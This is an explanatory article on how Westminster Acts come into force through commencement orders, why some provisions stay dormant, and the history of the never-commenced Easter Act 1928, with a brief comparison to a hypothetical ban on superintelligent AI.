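# Ministerial commencement powers and Westminster Acts never brought into force

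## How does an Act of Parliament come into force?

An Act of Parliament is a law that both Houses of the United Kingdom's Parliament at Westminster have passed and the monarch has formally approved. That approval, called Royal Assent, turns a bill into an Act, but the Act, or a part of it, takes legal effect only at its commencement, which may be the same day or years later. Parliament often leaves the date to a government minister, who sets it by signing a short legal instrument called a commencement order. If no minister ever signs one, the Act stays on the statute book (the body of laws that Parliament has passed and not repealed) without effect. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has not been brought into force in the 98 years since it was passed.

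### Royal Assent and the default rule

The last step in making an Act is Royal Assent. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) explains that the Speaker of each House notifies members of Assent, which takes effect when the second House is told. For bills that finish at the end of a parliamentary session, royal commissioners declare Assent at the ceremony that closes the session. The government tries not to ask the King for Assent too often, so a finished bill may have to wait until others are ready.

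If an Act sets no start date, it comes into force at the start of the day on which it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's approval. This rule is in section 4 of the Interpretation Act 1978, a general statute on interpreting legislation. An Act that receives Assent at four in the afternoon has therefore been in force since midnight. The courts had already taken that view in 1879 in *Tomlinson v Bullock*, which the official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (1978), cited in the recommendations that preceded the 1978 Act.

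Until 1793, an Act with no start date took effect from the first day of the session in which Parliament passed it. If a session opened in January and Parliament created a new crime in June, the crime covered things people had done lawfully in the spring. Parliament admitted in the preamble to the *Acts of Parliament (Commencement) Act 1793* that this rule was "liable to produce great and manifest injustice". The Act required the Clerk of the Parliaments to write the date of Royal Assent on every Act passed after 8 April 1793, and the Act took effect from that date unless Parliament had provided another. The date still appears just after the long title of every Act.

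Parliament can backdate a law if it does so expressly. *Handling a Bill in Parliament*, the government's guidance for the lawyers who draft its bills, requires a department to get the consent of the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers, before including a retrospective provision.

### The commencement clause

Many modern Acts replace the default with a commencement clause, which drafters often put at the very end of the bill. Erskine May, the standard handbook of parliamentary procedure, describes two of the usual forms in its *Commencement* paragraph. The Act may come into force a set period after Assent, or when a minister makes regulations to bring it into force. A bill can also set different commencement rules for different provisions.

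The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023, which dealt with the EU-derived law that Britain had kept after Brexit, sets out three ways for its provisions to come into force in a single section. Better Regulation, a legal publisher, reproduces that section in *Commencement, transitional and savings* (2023). Some provisions came into force "on the day on which this Act is passed". Section 18 came into force at the end of "the period of two months beginning with" that day. The rest start "on such day as a Minister of the Crown may by regulations appoint". Other Acts name a calendar date, such as the Interpretation Act 1978, which received Royal Assent on 20 July 1978 and came into force on 1 January 1979.

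The two-month gap is a convention. According to *Handling a Bill in Parliament*, an Act should not come into force sooner than two months after Royal Assent unless there is good reason, and a department that wants an earlier start normally needs the Law Officers' consent. For a consolidation Act, which restates existing law in one place, the interval is three months. The delay allows the Act to be published and gives people a reasonable time to read it before it applies to them. It may be unnecessary where an Act does not affect the general public.

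These forms leave Parliament with very different amounts of control. Leigh (1995), in *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit*, considered that Parliament has the most certainty when an Act commences on Assent or on a day named in the Act, but found the open-ended ministerial formula more common. His example was section 171(1) of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, under which provisions came into force on such day as the Secretary of State "may" appoint. This formula gives officials time to prepare, but it also lets the government bring in the law, in Leigh's phrase, "according to political expediency". A government that changes its mind needs another Act if Parliament has named the day, but it can get much the same result by not appointing a day if that choice is left to a minister.

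### Making a commencement order

A minister can bring parts of an Act into force simply by signing an order. The Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026), a running commentary on how Westminster makes law, describes a recent example. The Sentencing Act 2026 cuts the share of a sentence that most prisoners must serve before automatic release from a half to a third, and from two thirds to a half for certain more serious offenders. Parliament left the start date to ministers. On 8 June 2026 the then Prisons Minister, Lord Timpson, signed the Sentencing Act 2026 (Commencement No. 4) Order 2026, which set the date as 2 September. In July a new Prime Minister announced a pause to the changes, which ministers could arrange by revoking the order.

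A commencement order is normally a statutory instrument, the usual form for law that ministers make under powers given by an Act. Some Acts provide for commencement regulations instead, which have the same effect. Many important instruments need an affirmative resolution, a vote of approval in one or both Houses, but most commencement orders do not. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* lists them among the instruments that ministers need not lay before Parliament, meaning that they do not have to present a copy to either House. This is only drafting practice. The parent Act determines what control Parliament has over each instrument, so Parliament could require a vote on a particular commencement order by writing that into the Act.

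Acts often come into force in stages, as the words "Commencement No. 4" in the title of the sentencing order indicate. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 has the standard wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Commencement* (2018): "Different days may be appointed for different purposes." Under a clause like this, a minister can bring section 10 into force a year before section 11, or bring a single section into force for one purpose, such as making regulations, and hold it back for everything else.

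The Cabinet Office tells departments to keep the number of commencement orders and start dates to a minimum, and to coordinate with the Welsh Government where Welsh ministers control commencement in Wales. Measures that affect businesses or civil society organisations should start on either 6 April or 1 October.

### Using powers before the Act starts

The minister's power to start an Act comes from the Act itself, so the power would seem not to exist until the Act has started. Drafters often deal with this by bringing the commencement clause into force at once. In both the 2018 and the 2023 Acts, the list of provisions that start on passing includes the words "this section".

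Section 13 of the Interpretation Act 1978 lets people use certain powers in an Act before those powers come into force. It applies where all or part of an Act does not come into force immediately on its passing, and the Act gives someone power to make secondary legislation, appoint people, issue notices, draw up official forms or take any other step that the Act requires. Unless the Act shows a contrary intention, the holder may use the power at any time after the Act has passed, but only where this is "necessary or expedient" to bring the Act or one of its provisions into force, or to give it full effect once it is in force.

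Suppose Parliament creates a licensing authority for a trade and leaves the start date to a minister. Under section 13, the minister could appoint the authority's members, make the regulations that set its fees and settle the application form before commencement. The authority could not yet punish a trader for working without a licence, because the requirement to hold one would not be in force. Preparing a law may be hard to distinguish from applying it, but in *Regina (Raphael) v Highbury Corner Magistrates' Court and another* (2010), a licensing case, the High Court saw no reason for a "particularly narrow or restrictive approach" to section 13.

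### The status of an uncommenced provision

An uncommenced provision is a part of an Act that Parliament has passed and not repealed but that is not yet in force. It creates no offences, gives no one a right to sue or claim a payment, and imposes no duties. For example, section 15 of the Care Act 2014 provides a framework for a lifetime cap on what a person pays for social care. More than a decade later, no government has brought it into force, so no one can claim under it, however much they have spent on care.

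Judges do not apply a provision before it comes into force on the ground that Parliament plainly wanted it. Leigh notes that the courts have decided many cases while relevant legislation awaited commencement, without anticipating its effect. He suggests that anticipating it could offend against parliamentary sovereignty, the rule that Parliament may make or repeal any law, because a court would be giving the provision effect before Parliament had sanctioned it. Under the *Interpretation Act 1978*, where an Act repeals a provision and replaces it with a new one, the old provision remains in force until the new one starts. A delay therefore leaves the public with rules that Parliament voted to replace, which is inconvenient but better than a gap in the law.

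An uncommenced provision can still be brought into force years later, because no general rule makes an Act lapse through age. Under the Interpretation Act, a power given to the holder of an office passes to "the holder for the time being" unless an Act indicates otherwise. A Secretary of State in 2026 can therefore use a commencement power that Parliament gave to a predecessor decades ago, even if that predecessor was from another party. The Hansard Society says that ministers who wanted a care cap now might be able to start the relevant provisions without a new Act, although successive governments delayed the cap, redesigned it and finally abandoned it. Ministers may seldom want to start a very old provision, since the bodies it mentions may have disappeared and the law around it may have changed. Examples of ministers starting a provision after several decades are hard to find.

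An unused commencement power can also limit what ministers do in the meantime. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 contained a compensation scheme for victims of violent crime. The Home Secretary never brought it into force, and in the 1990s he introduced a cheaper scheme under the prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise for the Crown without needing an Act. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1995), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held by a majority that he had acted unlawfully while the statutory scheme remained unrepealed. The judges agreed that the statutory scheme had not displaced the prerogative, since it was not in force. The majority ruled against him because he had a duty to keep the commencement power under consideration and had in effect renounced it.

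### Why ministers wait

Most delays in commencement have ordinary causes. According to the Hansard Society, the main ones are that departments need time to build administrative systems, make the detailed regulations an Act requires, set up new public bodies and find the money. Parliament commonly settles the outline of a policy in the Act and leaves the fees, forms and procedures for later, so there may be no workable scheme to start on the day of Royal Assent.

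The public also needs notice. Where a new law will significantly affect business or civil society, the government has committed to publishing guidance 12 weeks before the regulations take effect. Officials may also have to design and test forms, or send circulars to the bodies that will apply the law. The *Guide to Making Legislation* gives staffing as another reason for delay. Departments short of staff often disband the bill team soon after Royal Assent, leaving the remaining work to colleagues who know the Act less well and may have other priorities.

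These causes do not explain why some provisions never start. In a House of Lords debate in November 2013, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013), one speaker accepted that there would be no problem if ministers started provisions as a matter of course once the arrangements were ready. "However, that is not what happens", the speaker said, and described the statute book as "littered with substantial parts of Acts" that have never had effect.

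Parliament could also make a law's commencement depend on events abroad. For example, it could ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI too capable for humans to control, but allow the ban to start only once other countries had adopted the same rule. Would that ban bind later governments, or would it never come into force, like the Easter Act?

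## Why has the Easter Act 1928 never been brought into force?

No government has brought the Easter Act 1928 into force because ministers want the Christian churches to agree on a fixed date for Easter first, and the churches have not agreed. The Act requires ministers to consider the churches' views but not to get their agreement. Parliament settled on this weaker wording in 1928 after arguing over a stricter version.

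### The date in section 1

At present Easter Day is the first Sunday after the full moon that falls on or next after 21 March. This full moon is calculated from tables and does not always match the moon in the sky. Lord Desborough, who took the bill through the House of Lords, said the astronomer Clavius drew up the tables for Pope Gregory XIII's calendar reform of 1582 (Hansard, 1928). Easter can fall on any of 35 dates, from 22 March to 25 April.

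Section 1 of the *Easter Act 1928* would make Easter Day the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April, so Easter would always fall between 9 and 15 April. In 2027, for example, the rule would give 11 April, two weeks after the actual date of 28 March. Ministers could no longer change the 2027 date by bringing the Act into force now, because the new rule applies only from "the calendar year next but one after the commencement". If they brought it into force in December 2026, the first Easter under the new rule would be on 9 April 2028.

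The Act's formula differs from the simpler "second Sunday in April" only when 1 April is a Sunday. In those years the second Sunday is 8 April, but the Act puts Easter on 15 April. An Easter on 8 April would put Passion Sunday, two weeks earlier, on 25 March, the Feast of the Annunciation. Captain Bourne, the Conservative backbencher who introduced the bill, told the Commons that the church authorities wanted to avoid that clash.

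The demand for a fixed date came mainly from business and schools. A railway company whose accounts ended on 31 March could have two Easters in one financial year and none in the next. School terms varied in length. Desborough had letters from bodies representing 800,000 cotton workers whose main holiday, Whitsun, moved with Easter. A League of Nations committee looked into the question from 1923.

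### The steps in section 2(2)

Section 2(2) of the *Easter Act 1928* leaves the start date to an Order in Council, which the monarch formally makes on ministers' advice. Before preparing a draft order, ministers must have regard to "any opinion officially expressed by any Church or other Christian body". They then lay the draft before both Houses of Parliament, and each House must approve it by resolution. The Houses can change the draft if both agree. Once they have approved it, the order "may be made", so the government could still decide not to make it.

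Most commencement orders need no vote, so Parliament kept unusual control over this one. Either House can block an order, but it cannot make ministers propose one.

The duty to "have regard" is a duty to consider. Lord Birkenhead, speaking for the government in July 1928, told the Lords that the clause did not "legally bind the Minister" to follow what the churches said. He argued that making an outside body's consent a legal precondition would reduce Parliament's authority, and that negotiations would be difficult if the other side had a formal veto (Hansard, 1928). The Archbishop of Canterbury agreed that the clause gave no church an "absolute and direct veto". To meet the condition, a minister must therefore consider a church's official objection, but can still lay a draft after disagreeing with it.

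The clause's supporters disagreed about how far a minister had to go to find out what the churches thought. Sir Henry Slesser, the Labour MP who proposed the clause, believed it would compel the minister to get the churches' opinions. Bourne thought the minister had to take account of an official opinion only if a church expressed one.

### How Parliament arrived at the wording

The bill that Bourne brought to the Commons on 17 February 1928 had none of these safeguards, and an Order in Council alone would have brought it into force. Slesser warned in that debate, reported in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1928), that a new Easter might "fall like a bolt from the blue". Major Kindersley, who supported Slesser, pointed out that the promoters kept talking about agreement among churches and states but had put nothing about it in the bill.

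The Home Secretary, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, answered by promising to have no part in fixing Easter without "the full assent of the ecclesiastical authorities". He also offered to add a clause preventing any order until the Commons had passed a resolution, and Slesser withdrew his motion to reject the bill. The clause later required approval by both Houses.

On 15 June Lord Hugh Cecil, MP for Oxford University, tried to turn the promise into law with an amendment. Before a draft order could go to Parliament, the Secretary of State would have had to certify that a fixed date was "generally acceptable to Christian people throughout Christendom" and that the governing bodies of the Church of England had approved it.

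Sir Vivian Henderson, the junior Home Office minister, objected that the other parties to the negotiations would know all along that they could veto the result, a point Birkenhead later repeated in the Lords. "You might as well really not carry out any negotiations at all," he said, according to Hansard (1928). Henderson also argued that nothing should fetter Parliament's own decision. Slesser answered this second point well, saying that Parliament uses its sovereignty just as much when it tells a minister to obtain a certificate as when it decides not to. He also doubted that a resolution was much protection, since the government could bring one on late in the evening and have its whips enforce party discipline to pass it.

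Other members thought the test unworkable. No one could say how a Home Secretary would find out the opinion of all Christendom, or whether "generally" meant 90 per cent. Sir Alfred Hopkinson said that the amendment was "not intended to work", and Mr Tinker warned that it might keep the bill from coming into operation until 1950. Cecil replied that the minister could practically sign the certificate the next day, because no church objected in principle. He withdrew the amendment when Bourne offered to accept Slesser's milder wording.

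Slesser also wanted to allow an order to set a different date for Easter if the negotiations produced one. He found it extraordinary to pass an Act fixing a date in order to negotiate about it. Henderson thought it easier to reach agreement around a single definite proposal, and the House rejected the amendment.

Members had very different expectations of the bill. Joynson-Hicks looked forward to "a friendly settlement", saying that the Archbishop of Canterbury was in touch with the Catholic Archbishop of Westminster, who had written to the Pope. Bourne hoped that the Act would at least open negotiations. Slesser predicted that neither the churches nor other countries would ever agree, but let the bill through because he considered it "innocuous and largely impotent". The bill received Royal Assent on 3 August.

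### Did other countries have to agree first?

*A Fixed Easter* (1928), a report from London on the February debate in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, accurately described the government's plan to negotiate an agreement between states and another between churches, followed by a resolution of both Houses. However, neither the bill nor the Act made commencement depend on a foreign government.

Supporters wanted the bill to prompt other countries to act. One compared it to ratifying a treaty on condition that other nations ratify it too. Another complained that on Easter, as on disarmament, "no one will take the first step". Joynson-Hicks thought it useless to ask other countries for their views unless Britain could say it was ready to act if they agreed.

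In February 1930 the government was consulting other European governments and would take no further steps until they replied, according to an answer reproduced in Law & Religion UK's *The date of Easter* (2015). That summer the Home Office asked Desborough to postpone a question about the Act while the talks continued, he told the Lords (Hansard, 1930). At a League of Nations conference in October 1931, some governments declared that the common good called for a fixed Easter, and most of those with a view on the date preferred the one in the British Act.

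The conference then asked the League to put the matter to the churches and report back by 30 April 1933. The British government decided to wait for the result. In March 1932, its spokesman assured the Lords that there could be "no question of an indefinite postponement" (Hansard, 1932).

### Churches waiting for one another

In the same debate Cosmo Lang, by then Archbishop of Canterbury, explained why the churches had not agreed on a fixed date. Hardly any objected on doctrinal grounds. The Church of England favoured a fixed date if the other great churches accepted it, and the Orthodox Church was prepared to support one if the Christian churches agreed. The League had received favourable replies from 82 Protestant churches or federations. The Holy See, the governing authority of the Roman Catholic Church, would consider a change only on the advice of an ecumenical council, a rare worldwide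 assembly of bishops. Lang concluded that the key was "in the hands of the Holy See".

The governments and Rome were also waiting for each other. Lang quoted a cardinal's unofficial letter, which Lang's predecessor had read to the Lords in 1921. It suggested that the Holy See would approve the change if the principal governments asked for it almost unanimously. The Holy See's position had since hardened, and the governments had meanwhile sent the question back to the churches.

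Rome later became more flexible. The Second Vatican Council said in the 1960s that the Catholic Church would accept a fixed date if the churches could agree. But the Orthodox churches had to agree among themselves before they could change anything. In 1980 the Bishop of Chelmsford told the Lords that their patriarchates, the senior Orthodox churches, would have to meet in a synod, and that they had been waiting for one for 800 years.

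The churches' aim was also changing. In a debate reported by Hansard (1984), the Bishop of London thought a common date, which all churches would share but which could still follow the moon, was more likely than a fixed one. In 1999 the Bishop of Oxford described proposals for a common date and said that churches of all denominations would strongly oppose a fixed one.

The Act would still be unusable if a common date for Easter followed the moon. Section 1 contains only one formula for the date, and Slesser had argued in 1928 that an order could not lawfully substitute another. If he was right, even moving the fixed Sunday by a week would have required the amendment that the Commons rejected, and a date based on the moon would almost certainly need a new Act.

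### From considering opinions to requiring consent

In 1932 Desborough asked the government whether a church could stop the reform by objecting to it. When the bill was being drafted, he had thought that the churches only had to be consulted. The government's spokesman did not answer this. By 1939 the Home Secretary, Samuel Hoare, was calling it "impossible" to bring the Act into force until the religious communities agreed, in an answer quoted in Who Runs Britain's *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?*, a University of Lincoln article. A later Home Secretary, Chuter Ede, said the government had not acted because there was no general agreement among the churches (Hansard, 1946).

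Ede was less strict two years later. According to The Spectator's *A Fixed Easter* (1948), he saw great advantages in a fixed Easter and did not think one church's opposition should necessarily prevent action. In a letter to the same magazine, also titled *A Fixed Easter*, Slesser (1948) recalled his amendment as requiring that the churches be consulted. He still opposed going ahead, because Rome could not agree at the time and the country would have two Easters. In 1951 the Labour MP Sir Richard Acland tried and failed to remove the Act's clause about church opinion.

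Lord Merthyr told a minister that there was "not a word in the Act" about obtaining the churches' agreement (Hansard, 1975). Lord Harris of Greenwich, for the Home Office, accepted that Merthyr had quoted the Act accurately, but the Home Secretary did not think it right to proceed without the support of "an overwhelming number of Churches in this country".

Five years later Lord Belstead gave a different explanation in Hansard (1980). He said successive governments had always taken the words about having regard to church opinion to mean that "one wanted a view agreed by the Churches". This gets the history wrong, because the demand for full assent came from Joynson-Hicks's promise in February 1928, four months before the clause was added, and Cecil had withdrawn the amendment that would have made something like it a legal condition. Later ministers kept the promise and sometimes explained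 it as the meaning of the Act. Belstead confirmed to another peer that, "on this particular matter", it was government policy to get the consent of all interested parties before legislating.

The Act sets conditions for making an order but does not require ministers to make one when those conditions are met, so ministers were entitled to want more than the legal minimum. Lord Elton took this position in 1984, accepting that the clause "does not enjoin conformity" but calling conformity very desirable. He said that if Britain went ahead without the Orthodox churches, many years would have two Easter Days, and that if it left out the other churches too, nine years out of 17 would have three.

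Ministers also varied in how much agreement they wanted. In 1946 they wanted general agreement, and in 1975 they wanted the support of an overwhelming number of British churches. In 1980 Belstead considered the Orthodox view important, but in Hansard (1981) he spoke at one point of general agreement among the Western churches. Because no one had defined how much agreement was enough, it was impossible to show that the churches had reached it.

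The question came up regularly in Parliament. Hansard's index lists about 90 items of business that mentioned the Act between 1928 and 2001. In Hansard (1994), Earl Ferrers told Lord Airedale that he was giving the same answer that Lord Airedale and his predecessors had received 28 times in 33 years. The Bishop of Sheffield suggested repealing the Act to end the annual question, but Ferrers thought this would be a "fairly extravagant" use of repeal. In 1999 the Earl of Dartmouth introduced a bill to force commencement, but he withdrew it after its second reading, the first main debate.

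Recent governments have kept the same position. In March 2015 the business minister Jo Swinson said there was "no indication that the Churches are keen" on the Act's date. The National Secular Society's *Minister* (2022) quotes a letter from her successor Paul Scully, who accepted that businesses and schools would benefit from a fixed date but did not think it suitable "without input and agreement from the Church or other Christian Bodies". Parallel Parliament's *Easter Act 1928* (2026) records the latest answer, from 13 April 2026, in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the Department for Business and Trade was responsible for the decision, kept it under review and considered whether the churches agreed on a fixed date.

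### Easter as a precedent

The Easter Act shows that a law's commencement can depend on outsiders' agreement even when Parliament has refused to give them a veto. Ministers could have gone ahead without the churches, but that would have meant a public quarrel, while waiting meant answering one awkward question a year. Softer wording in the commencement clause made little difference to that choice. The Act sets no deadline, which might have made a difference because a minister would eventually have had to act or explain to Parliament why not.

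The Act is also weak evidence that passing a law first encourages others to follow. The League of Nations was studying the date of Easter five years before the Act, and the governments at the 1931 conference may well have taken the same view without it. The churches whose consent was missing had little reason to care what Westminster had passed.

The comparison with a ban on superintelligence is limited, however, because very little depended on the date of Easter. Belstead could answer a complaint about badly spaced bank holidays with "it is most unfair, but that is life", which no minister could say about a technology that might escape human control. Higher stakes would give a government much more reason to press other countries for agreement and to bring the law into force once they agreed.

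They would also make the agreement harder to reach. No church gained an advantage over others by keeping a movable Easter, and none had a reason to pretend to accept a fixed date and then ignore it. But a country that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain a commercial or military lead, and might hide what it was doing.

Acting alone would also have different results for Easter and for a ban on superintelligence. Most of the value of a fixed Easter depended on other countries adopting it too. If Britain had moved first, its banks and shops would have closed on different days from France's. A British ban on superintelligence would stop development in Britain even if no other country joined, though the work might move abroad. Ministers' practical reason for delaying a fixed Easter would therefore apply only partly to a ban.

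## How much legislation has never been commenced, and why?

No one knows exactly how much legislation ministers have left uncommenced, because the government keeps no central record. The most quoted estimate is that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that never came fully into force. Acts that have never come into force at all, like the Easter Act 1928, are far rarer. Ministers usually leave a provision uncommenced because it costs too much, because a new government does not want it, or because it would not work as drafted. They have also held some provisions in reserve and never needed them.

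### The estimate of 480 Acts

The Hansard Society attributes the estimate to the House of Lords Library, the research service for peers, and dates it to 2022. In *Legislation*, a Lords debate about bills that leave most of their detail to ministers, the Conservative peer Lord Norton (2022) gave almost the same figure, "over 480 Acts", which he credited to "one study" without naming it. Neither the Hansard Society nor Norton explains how the figure was reached, and it is unclear whether the Library did the counting or passed on someone else's result.

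The figure counts an Act with one dormant schedule the same as an Act with nothing in force. It probably also includes some Acts of 2019 and 2020 that were only waiting for departments to finish preparing. It may include provisions that Parliament repealed before ministers commenced them, which would no longer be on the statute book.

Norton took the volume of unused law as one sign that governments pass legislation they do not need. Some of it probably was unnecessary, but the volume alone does not show this, since a minister may leave a useful provision uncommenced because the Treasury will not pay for it.

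### Earlier counts

Official figures from the 1990s are much lower. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay of Clashfern, believed that about 120 Acts passed since 1920 were not fully in force, but said that an accurate count would cost too much (Hansard, 1993). In 1995 a junior minister in his department told the Commons that some 3,300 public general Acts (those that apply to everyone) from before the end of 1990 were still on the statute book. About 100 of them, or 3 per cent, were not fully in force, including 40 from 1980 or earlier (Hansard).

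The fullest official account is *Bringing Acts of Parliament into Force* (Cm 3595), a command paper that the government formally presented to Parliament in 1997. It covered Acts passed from May 1979 to December 1992. According to Lord Nathan's summary in the Lords that July (Hansard, 1997), 69 of the 810 Acts passed in that period, or 8.5 per cent, still had at least one section not in force by March 1997.

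Nathan thought the list represented wasted parliamentary time. Lord McIntosh of Haringey, replying for the new Labour government, said the record was "not that bad", because most of the 69 Acts had only one or two unimplemented sections. His point matters for anyone using the list's headline percentage, because an Act could appear on the list even if nearly all of it was in force.

In June 2010 the government produced another list, this time of uncommenced sections and schedules in Acts passed since 1997. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013), Norton said he had counted 147 Acts on it. One Act had 45 sections and seven schedules wholly or partly not in force, but he found only one Act that was entirely dormant.

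*Legislation in limbo* (2013), a blog post about the same list, names two wholly dormant Acts, both passed in 2010 and only months old when officials compiled the list. One protected tenants whose landlords' properties were being repossessed, and ministers had brought it into force by the time of the post. The other, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, came into force in August 2016. Whether one or two Acts were wholly dormant, the list does not support the idea that ministers often shelve whole Acts for good.

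### Why the figures differ

The count of 147 is more than double the 69 in the command paper, although each covers about 13 years of legislation. But the 1997 paper left out every Act less than four years old, whereas the 2010 list included Acts that had only just received Royal Assent, so the increase does not prove that ministers became twice as likely to abandon legislation. Nathan had predicted that a list for the years after 1992 would show a higher percentage for this reason.

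A count of uncommenced legislation depends heavily on its date, because some provisions are only delayed. In January 1978 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, listed six recent Acts with parts not yet in force, in an answer printed in Hansard (1978). The list included almost all of the Bail Act 1976 and most of the Guard Dogs Act 1975. The Bail Act came into force three months later and still governs bail in England and Wales, but the sections of the Guard Dogs Act that would have required kennels to hold a licence never came into force.

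The estimate of 480 also seems at least plausible given the older figures, although at first it appears not to fit them well. If only about 100 Acts from before 1991 had dormant parts, about 380 of the 480 must date from the following 30 years. Norton's 147 Acts in 13 years is about 11 a year, or roughly 340 over 30 years. This is a rough check, since ministers will have commenced some of the provisions in those 147 Acts after 2010.

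### A record that no one keeps

The 1997 command paper was a response to the Lords committee on procedure, which in 1996 had recommended an annual report listing every provision that was neither repealed nor in force, with the reason for each delay. McIntosh did not promise an annual report. He said there would be a second paper, covering Acts passed up to the end of 1994, only if a planned public database of legislation was delayed beyond 1999.

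In January 2001 an MP asked how many Acts passed before 1997, 1995 and 1990 had sections not yet in force. The government again refused to give figures, although it had published much of this information less than four years earlier. A minister replied that the information was "not immediately available" and would cost too much to collect (Hansard (2001)).

Ministers had given the same answer since at least 1977, when Michael Foot, then Leader of the Commons, told an MP that "no central record of this information is kept" (Hansard, 1977). Margaret Thatcher also refused to provide it, citing the cost (Hansard, 1983). Rees's list of 1978 shows that a single department could provide the information for its own legislation, so the difficulty lay in collecting and combining answers from every department.

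In 2018 a peer asked why the government had been able to list uncommenced provisions for 1997 to 2010 but not for later years. Lord Young of Cookham answered that the Cabinet Office held no central list, but promised a note for the libraries of both Houses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Acts* (2018). In April 2026 the government was asked for the number of Acts affected, the total number of provisions and their distribution among departments. The minister gave no numbers and said that each department was responsible for "ensuring adequate resourcing to keep uncommenced legislation under review", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

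Ministers have also referred questioners to the official legislation website, which shows whether a provision is in force. That is enough to check a single section, but to get a national total, a researcher would have to go through decades of Acts and decide how to count provisions that are in force only for some purposes or in some places.

Parliament does learn some of the reasons for delay. Lord Gardiner of Kimble, replying to Norton in 2013, said that the government published an assessment of every Act three to five years after it passed, with an explanation for any provision not yet commenced. But each assessment covers only one Act, and a delay that is reasonable at first may last much longer than five years.

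Other countries with similar parliaments publish lists of Acts with provisions awaiting commencement. Sonja Zivak, a government drafter in Western Australia, compares the United Kingdom with Australia, New Zealand and Canada in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2020). New Zealand's report for 2019 listed 26 such Acts, and the responsible department explained each one. Canada's list for the same year had 18, although it covered only provisions more than nine years old. New Zealand passed 61 Acts in 2018, against 34 in the United Kingdom, so a busy legislature can evidently keep such a record.

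Zivak also found that 19 of those 34 British Acts left some or all of their commencement to ministers. In New Zealand, only three of the 61 Acts let the government decide when the whole Act would start, and two of those set a time limit. British ministers therefore have many more chances to leave legislation uncommenced, even if they rarely do so.

### Cost

The lifetime cap on care costs in section 15 of the Care Act 2014 is the best-known recent case of a provision that governments said they could not afford. The Act received Royal Assent in May 2014. The government planned to introduce the cap in England in April 2016 at £72,000, with the state paying for care beyond that limit. In July 2015, after councils warned about pressure on their budgets, it postponed the start to 2020, and it later dropped that date too.

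Boris Johnson's government revived the policy in 2021 with a cap of £86,000, to start in October 2023. Ministers then postponed the start to October 2025 to leave councils more money for existing services. The Labour government elected in July 2024 cancelled the plan within weeks, saying its predecessor had not set aside the funds. Section 15 is still on the statute book.

These governments could postpone the cap each time by ministerial decision, without having to persuade Parliament to vote against it. Postponement is much easier to defend than repeal because ministers can say they still support the principle. The cost of the cap would also have appeared in the next budget, while the people it was meant to help could not yet claim the benefits.

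### A change of policy or government

Zivak cites research suggesting that a government is most likely to shelve a law after an election brings another party to power. The risk is also high when a minority government has accepted a measure it dislikes in return for votes on something else. Private members' bills, which individual MPs or peers introduce, carry a similar risk if ministers let them pass without wanting them.

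Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 came out of a political compromise after the Leveson Inquiry into the conduct of the press. The parties agreed to give newspapers a financial reason to join an officially recognised regulator. A publisher that stayed outside might have had to pay both sides' legal costs in libel and privacy cases, even if it won. The Act received Royal Assent in April 2013 under the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition.

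Most national newspapers refused to join such a regulator and campaigned against section 40. The Conservatives, by then governing without the Liberal Democrats, consulted on whether to bring it into force and promised in their 2017 manifesto to repeal it. In March 2018 ministers announced that they would not commence it, arguing that it could harm a free press already under financial strain. For 11 years, until Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024, any Culture Secretary could have brought it into force by signing an order, but would have faced opposition from the newspapers.

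Some politicians expect this outcome when they vote. Baroness Royall of Blaisdon, then leader of the Labour peers, told the 2013 debate that an MP had been overheard saying a Lords amendment did not matter "because they won't implement it anyway". The story is second-hand, but it describes a real temptation for a government to accept an unwelcome amendment to get its bill through, then rely on the commencement clause to keep the amendment from taking effect.

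A minister may also decide not to commence a provision because of new evidence. The Football Spectators Act 1989 would have required spectators to carry membership cards. While Parliament was considering the bill, a crush at the Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, which eventually killed 97 people, led to a public inquiry under Lord Justice Taylor. The Act received Royal Assent in November 1989, before Taylor had finished. His final report, two months later, advised against the card scheme. Ministers did not start the scheme, and Parliament repealed it in 2006. McIntosh used this case to argue against fixed commencement dates, saying it would have been a great pity to introduce the cards before the report was ready.

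### Schemes that would not work

Part II of the Family Law Act 1996 would have let couples divorce without proving that one of them was at fault. It would first have required the person seeking a divorce to attend an information meeting, which the government hoped would save some marriages and steer other couples towards mediation. After the Act received Royal Assent in July 1996, officials piloted the meetings. The results were disappointing, and in January 2001 the Lord Chancellor announced that he would ask Parliament to repeal the new divorce procedure.

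Parliament did not repeal Part II until 2014. In 2020 it passed a different no-fault divorce law, without the compulsory meetings, which came into force in 2022. Ministers' decision not to commence Part II spared couples an ineffective procedure, but it also left the old rules about fault in place for another two decades.

The problems with Part III of the Charities Act 1992, which contained new rules for street and door-to-door collections, emerged from consultation rather than a trial. In July 1994 a government report on deregulation recorded concern that the practical consequences of some of the Act had been "insufficiently thought through". Officials consulted, published the results in January 1996 and planned a working group for that September, aiming to start Part III in June 1998. Nathan told the Lords in July 1997 that the working group had still not met. Parliament included another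 collections scheme in the Charities Act 2006, but ministers did not bring that into force either.

A fault in an Act can delay its commencement even when nearly everyone supports it. The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 made it easier for an injured person to claim directly from the insurer of a bankrupt individual or an insolvent company. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had proposed it, and the Commons approved it without a debate. It was delayed because it did not cover every kind of insolvency it needed to, although *Legislation in limbo* called the reason "obscure". Parliament had to amend the Act in 2015 before ministers could bring it into force in 2016.

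### Reserve powers and leftovers

Parliament sometimes passes a provision hoping it will never be needed. Schedule 1 to the Representation of the People Act 1985 could come into force only if the Secretary of State was satisfied that it was necessary to prevent serious abuse of postal voting in Northern Ireland. McIntosh said in 1997 that he could not rule out the need for an order but that everyone should hope to avoid one. A count of uncommenced law would include the schedule, although keeping it out of force was the desired outcome.

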